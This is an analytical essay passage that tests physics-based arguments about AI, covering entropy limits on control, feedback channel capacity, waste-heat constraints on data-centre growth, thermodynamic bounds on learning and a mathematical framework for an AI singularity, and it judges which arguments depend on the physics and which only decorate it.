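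Suppose an AI gives one of 1,024 equally likely answers, half of them harmful. The entropy is 10 bits. A filter like the one Melo and colleagues described, which replaces every harmful answer with the same refusal, uses one bit of information per answer: whether it is harmful. Filtering lowers the entropy to 5.5 bits, so one bit of information has removed 4.5 bits of entropy. This doesn't break the bound, because replacing every answer with the refusal would remove all 10 bits without using any information about the answers. The filter uses its one bit to keep the harmless answers. The bound doesn't determine how hard it is to recognise harmful ones.

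The bound also doesn't distinguish good control from bad. A controller that always leaves the lamp on removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it off. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it. The minimum energy needed to erase the information is negligible, at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for a gigabyte of observations at room temperature.

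A more practical concern is how much people can tell an AI about what they want. In a common training method, people compare two answers and choose the better one. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that each comparison provides about one or two bits of information. A million comparisons would then provide at most 250 kilobytes, about the text of a short novel. A language model has already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, so although 250 kilobytes seems very little for describing them, the comparisons may only have to select among patterns the model knows.

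The paper predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap in capacity between the AI and the human, but it can't calculate that number for real models because nobody knows the quantities involved. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity and derives a minimum error from that limit, but it also lists measuring the capacity as future work. Both papers could eventually produce useful limits, but for now they describe how the limits would depend on unmeasured quantities.

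Ellen and Landry's inequality has the same gap. The closest established result is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies to AI agents in the form

H(output) ≥ H(E) − C,

where H(E) is the entropy of the disturbances and C is now the capacity of the controller's channel in bits. If 10 bits of disturbance arrive each second and the controller can handle 7, at least 3 bits get through. This looks like the proof that Ellen and Landry need, but those 3 bits might affect only the colour of the machines' paint. A thick wall also keeps out heat and cold without measuring anything, so the calculation should count only the disturbances that get past such passive protection. To show that the machinery must become lethal, Ellen and Landry would have to estimate how many of the remaining disturbances threaten human life, and show that they exceed the capacity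 of any possible controller.

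## Tests that separate sound arguments from decorative ones

A physics argument is decorative if its conclusion would be equally well supported without the physics. Some arguments in the eight cases so far are decorative. Others start from a real limit but rely on a false or unproven assumption to get from that limit to their conclusion about AI.

| Limit | Claim about AI | Assumption that carried the conclusion | Outcome |
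|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | AI can't solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities | The only method is to try them all | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing so |
| Landauer's bound, for encryption keys | AI can't break encryption | An attacker has to guess the key | Guessing a 256-bit key is still hopeless, but AI found mathematical weaknesses in other cryptography |
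| Landauer's bound, for the brain | A hard takeoff can't happen | Hardware stays conventional, and its efficiency sets the pace | The account of wires failed, and the rest is an engineering forecast |
| Energy supply and chip design | Superintelligence won't come | It needs as much computation as a brain simulation, or software can't improve much | One deadline for chips passed years ago, and the latest runs to the end of 2027 |
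| Computational irreducibility | Nobody can guarantee that AI is safe | A guarantee requires predicting everything the AI will do | Engineers can prove some limits on unpredictable programs, but nobody can yet define "harmful" precisely |
| Chaos | Superintelligence would be little more powerful than people | Power depends on long forecasts without correction | AI improved weather forecasts, but nobody has beaten the two-week limit in a real one |
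| Dissipative adaptation | People should accelerate AI | Nature favours whatever dissipates more, and people should follow nature | The theory supports only a tendency under certain conditions |
| The second law and limits on control | AI will drift out of control | Disorder in its behaviour must rise, or its harmful effects must outrun any controller | The entropy law fails in simple examples, and nobody has measured the harmful effects |

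In most rows the physics or mathematics was sound, so a reader who checked only that part would have missed the problem.

### Six questions to ask

1. Does the limit govern the operation that the task requires? Landauer's bound limits how many keys an ordinary computer can guess, but Weis factored an 896-bit number with a method that doesn't involve guessing.
2. How much headroom is left? Bremermann's limit is more than thirty orders of magnitude above what an AI chip does today, so it won't slow chips down any time soon.
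3. Would the conclusion survive if the physics were deleted? The case for letting many people experiment with AI, in the Notes on e/acc, would be just as good without any thermodynamics.
4. Does the argument also prove that humans can't do what they do? No procedure can tell whether every possible program will stop, yet programmers settle the question for particular programs whenever they review each other's code, as Markov (2014) points out in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.
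5. Does it swap a limit in principle for a limit of present engineering? Cannell wrote "thermodynamic" when describing the limits of conventional chips.
6. Does it commit to a number or a date? Dettmers did, which is why anyone can check the forecasts about chips.

The most important questions are whether the limit applies to what an AI has to do and whether the conclusion needs the physics. If either answer is no, the physics gives no reason to believe the conclusion, though there may be other good reasons. For example, Fadli's advice to keep testing AI systems after release is sensible even though the law of ethical entropy is not.

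### Where the tests mislead

When a technology is far below a fundamental limit, that limit won't stop progress soon, but something else might. In 2014 Markov compared several forecasts for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extended versions of Bremermann's limit left room for another 150 or 600 years of doubling. The chip industry's own roadmap, the forecast needed for planning a chip factory, gave it 10 to 20 years for technical and economic reasons.

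Even the industry's own forecasts were sometimes too optimistic. An early one predicted 10-gigahertz processors by a time when real ones ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel had cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The obstacle was heat, though it had nothing to do with Landauer's bound. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd warns that even ingenious designers may never reach the limits calculated there.

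An argument from present engineering can be a better forecast than one from fundamental physics, but it is a mistake to present it as permanent. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a standard optics formula gives the smallest spot that a lens can focus. For the lasers in Markov's example, which have a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the formula gives about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used these lasers for the chip generations named 45 to 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that its blurred image came out closer to the circuit they wanted. The formula was correct for a single spot, but they didn't need a sharp image of the mask.

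Some fundamental limits do leave little room for improvement. Markov singles out a 1988 result about splitting one long computation among many processors. Ignoring constant factors, a signal can reach at most about t³ processors in t steps in three-dimensional space. Each can do at most t steps of work in that time, so together they can do at most about t⁴ steps. A job that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps, however many processors share it. On a flat chip, the signal reaches only about t² processors, so the minimum is about 10,000 steps. Many parallel programs already spend much of their time on communication, so this limit deserves more attention from engineers than Bremermann's.

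The comparison with humans supports only limited conclusions. A working brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts, but not that anyone can build it from silicon or that anything much more intelligent is possible. People can't guarantee their own good behaviour either, but that isn't very reassuring if an AI could do far more damage than a person.

A precise argument can still be wrong. Stiefel and Coggan gave an exact power figure for a superintelligence, but it came from a simulated mouse brain. Wolfram gave no number for how unpredictable an AI would be, yet the warning about surprises was reasonable. When the tests disagree, the one about the operation should count for more than the one about numbers.

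### How much heat the Earth can shed

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, the March 2026 paper behind the opening example about Landauer's bound, also argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades" will be the Earth's limited ability to get rid of heat. Its concern is fossil and nuclear fuels, which add heat that would otherwise have stayed locked in the fuel. It treats solar and wind power as safe because their energy was already arriving from the Sun.

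The basic argument is older than modern AI. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that if human energy use kept growing at the same rate, it would produce heat comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

The physics behind this is firm. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has to radiate the same amount into space to keep a steady temperature. The power it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature T. If people add heat equal to a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, and nothing else changes, the temperature rises by

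ΔT = T × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1].

If f is 1 per cent and the average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, the warming is about 0.7 degrees. The true figure would probably be higher. When Balbi and Lingam applied the formula to a published forecast for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 degrees, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54.

One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam put the present effect of human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, so heat on this scale would be a serious problem. All human energy use currently adds about 0.04 watts per square metre. Data centres, which used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, add 0.0001.

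To reach 1 per cent, data centres would have to use about 22,000 times as much power as they do now, which is only a little over 14 doublings.

### The growth rate decides the date

How long 14 doublings take depends on how fast demand grows. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2025 across all data centres and by 50 per cent in those built mainly for AI. It projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is growth of about 14 per cent a year.

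| If all data centres' electricity use grows by | Doubling time | Time to reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year, like AI-focused centres in 2025 | 1.7 years | 25 years |
| 17% a year, like all data centres in 2025 | 4.4 years | 64 years |
| 14% a year, as projected to 2030 | 5.2 years | 74 years |
| 2% a year, like world energy use since 1800 | 35 years | 500 years |
| 93 terawatt-hours every year, the average projected increase | Lengthens over time | 113,000 years |

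Growth of 14 per cent a year and growth of a steady 93 terawatt-hours a year, as in the last two rows, would look almost identical on a graph until 2030. After that, they lead to dates more than a hundred thousand years apart, and no law of physics determines which is closer to the truth.

Errors in the physics matter much less. If the Earth could tolerate ten times as much heat, growth of 17 per cent a year would reach the limit only 15 years later. Counting the heat from power stations as well as from the data centres might triple the total, which would bring the date forward by seven years.

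Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make a similar argument but give dates. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, and in 1,000 years if it grew by 1 per cent. The calculation wrongly applies the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all the energy people produce, which is about 360 times what data centres use. It also wrongly starts from around 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates, when the surface is already at 288 kelvin.

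Correcting both mistakes, and counting only data centres, moves the first date from 67 years away to about 101. Even a 360-fold error changes the answer by decades, whereas choosing a growth rate of 1 per cent instead of 15 per cent changes it by centuries. By the corrected date, data centres would use about 11,000 times as much energy as humanity produces today. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons growth might slow long before then, including electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of text to train on.

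### The planetary argument under all six tests

The heat balance does govern the paper's subject. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and this would be true even if Landauer's bound were zero. So the bound adds nothing to the argument, despite its prominence in the paper. A reversible computer would help only by using less electricity.

Exempting solar power is nearly right. Balbi and Lingam explain that solar panels add some heat if they are darker than the ground they cover, because they absorb light that the planet would otherwise reflect. If panels that reflect 5 per cent of sunlight and turn 20 per cent into electricity stand on sand that reflects 35 per cent, they absorb an extra 30 per cent of the light. Each joule of electricity then adds at most 1.5 joules of heat, compared with 3 joules for a nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into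 electricity. On dark ground, the panels would add almost no heat.

The physical limit leaves headroom of a factor of 22,000, but practical limits are much closer. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about sixty times all the energy that people now produce, so someone would first have to build that supply. Several shortages are already slowing data centres, and the IEA expects one of them, in advanced memory, to last until at least the end of 2027. It also says that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets. Capital is already one of the bottlenecks, though the paper's forecast that it will not be the main one may eventually come true.

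Comparing AI with other human activities shows that the heat balance limits growth in total energy use from fuels, and that AI matters only as far as it drives that growth. Steelworks, cars and heated houses also release heat, and data centres account for less than 0.3 per cent of human energy use.

The paper also treats a feature of present technology as fixed when it describes waste heat as "strictly proportional" to the scale and speed of computation. That is roughly true of one machine running one program. Across the industry, the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, while newer uses such as video and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Computation can therefore grow much faster than heat, by an amount that depends on how efficient engineers make it and what customers use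 it for.

The paper does badly on numbers and dates. It defines an absolute ceiling on the heat the Earth can take, and a margin between that ceiling and present use, but gives no value for either. Its timeframe, "the coming decades", barely fits growth of 17 per cent a year and is far too short for growth of 2 per cent.

The paper's warning about fuel-powered growth depends on physics, because the warning disappears if we delete the physics. Much of the other physics in the paper is decorative. The paper rejects any halt to AI's growth because increasing complexity is one of the "physical imperatives of the universe", which treats a tendency as a duty, as the Notes on e/acc do. It also compares middle managers to "cooling rods" that do no external work, and proposes that AI could cut this waste. But a manager's body gives off about 100 watts whether or not the work is useful, so that heat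 doesn't measure the waste the paper describes.

The paper's example about shipping is better. By its figures, computing better routes for the world's 40,000 largest ships would save roughly 10,000 joules of fuel for every joule of computing. This may be right, but it is a claim about shipping, and the paper cites no data for it.

Finally, the paper recommends keeping humanity's total heat output at or below today's level, which would limit AI to the energy it saves elsewhere. The heat balance doesn't require such a strict cap, since total output could rise to about sixty times today's level before the direct warming reached 0.7 degrees. Greenhouse gases are a much better reason to burn less fuel now, because their present effect is nearly seventy times that of all human waste heat.

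### A limit on learning

Takahashi and Hayashi are more careful about what their limit covers. They want to measure how much an AI learns for each joule of energy. In their main result, a system that releases heat Q at temperature T while learning can retain at most

Q / (kT ln 2)

new bits about its environment. The system has to work in repeated cycles, end each cycle with the same entropy as it began, and count the energy needed to prepare any blank memory. At room temperature, the maximum is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

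They illustrate their method with two sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model. The version with a billion parameters encodes each token (a word or part of a word) of a test text in 0.46 fewer bits than the version with 410 million. Over a billion tokens, that saves about 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules, so the extra training saved about 0.1 bits per joule.

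The two figures count different things, so dividing one by the other does not measure headroom. With a test text ten times as long, the same two models would score 1 bit per joule instead of 0.1 without having learned anything more. Takahashi and Hayashi do not treat the ratio as headroom, and they say that the 0.1 depends on their conventions.

A fairer estimate starts from how much the model could store. If each of its billion parameters held 16 useful bits, learning them would release at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of heat. Training used an estimated 7 billion joules, about twenty orders of magnitude more. This supports the conclusion that the diminishing returns from larger training runs come from algorithms and engineering rather than thermodynamic limits.

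The paper goes slightly beyond its assumptions when it turns from learning to control, meaning how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. It first calls a similar limit on control per joule plausible, but later states that control per joule "is bounded" and supports this only with a sketch of an argument. The overstatement matters little, because the paper presents the combined limit on learning and control as a yardstick that needs further assumptions.

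### Conditions for a runaway

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when an AI that improves itself could reach infinite capability in a finite time. Suppose its capability I grows according to

dI/dt = aIᵖ,

where a is 0.1 per year and I starts at 1. If p is 1, capability grows exponentially and is about 2.7 after ten years. If p is 2, it equals 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite after ten years. The dividing line is p = 1.

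Physical limits enter through a ceiling on how fast a data centre can process information, given its power, cooling, memory and connections:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here φ is the ceiling, and Φ describes how much more each unit of processing achieves as the AI's capability, I, increases. The theorem rules out infinite capability if the ceiling stays finite and Φ grows roughly in proportion to I or more slowly. It needs both conditions. If Φ grows with the square of I, the equation gives infinite capability in ten years even on a constant power supply.

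The theorem and the paper's conclusion both include the condition on Φ. The highlights at the front omit it and describe the paper as showing when physical limits "alone guarantee no runaway". Power and bandwidth can be measured directly, but the paper gives no measurement of Φ for any real AI.

One of the paper's worked cases, in which the capital available for building computers becomes infinite at a finite date, breaks the theorem's conditions. Jafari and colleagues conclude that capability still stays finite if p is at most 1, but the theorem requires a to stay bounded, and here a grows without limit. For example, if a is 1/(10 − t) and p is 1, capability is 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite after ten years. A finite power supply would prevent this, so a physical limit would have supported the conclusion here.

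The capability scale has a more basic problem. Capability rises by 1 each time the ratio of an AI's error on a set of tests to the lowest possible error falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. An AI with eight times the minimum error can therefore gain at most ln 8, or about 2.1. If the minimum is genuine, capability on this scale can't become infinite under any laws of physics. The paper also counts an infinite rate of improvement at a finite level of capability as a singularity, and the scale doesn't rule that out.

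Jafari and colleagues suggest that operators could use the paper's tests to "certify safety". But ruling out infinite capability doesn't rule out a hard takeoff. On a scale without a maximum, capability that doubled every week would be 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times higher after a year, and the growth would still count as nonsingular under the framework.
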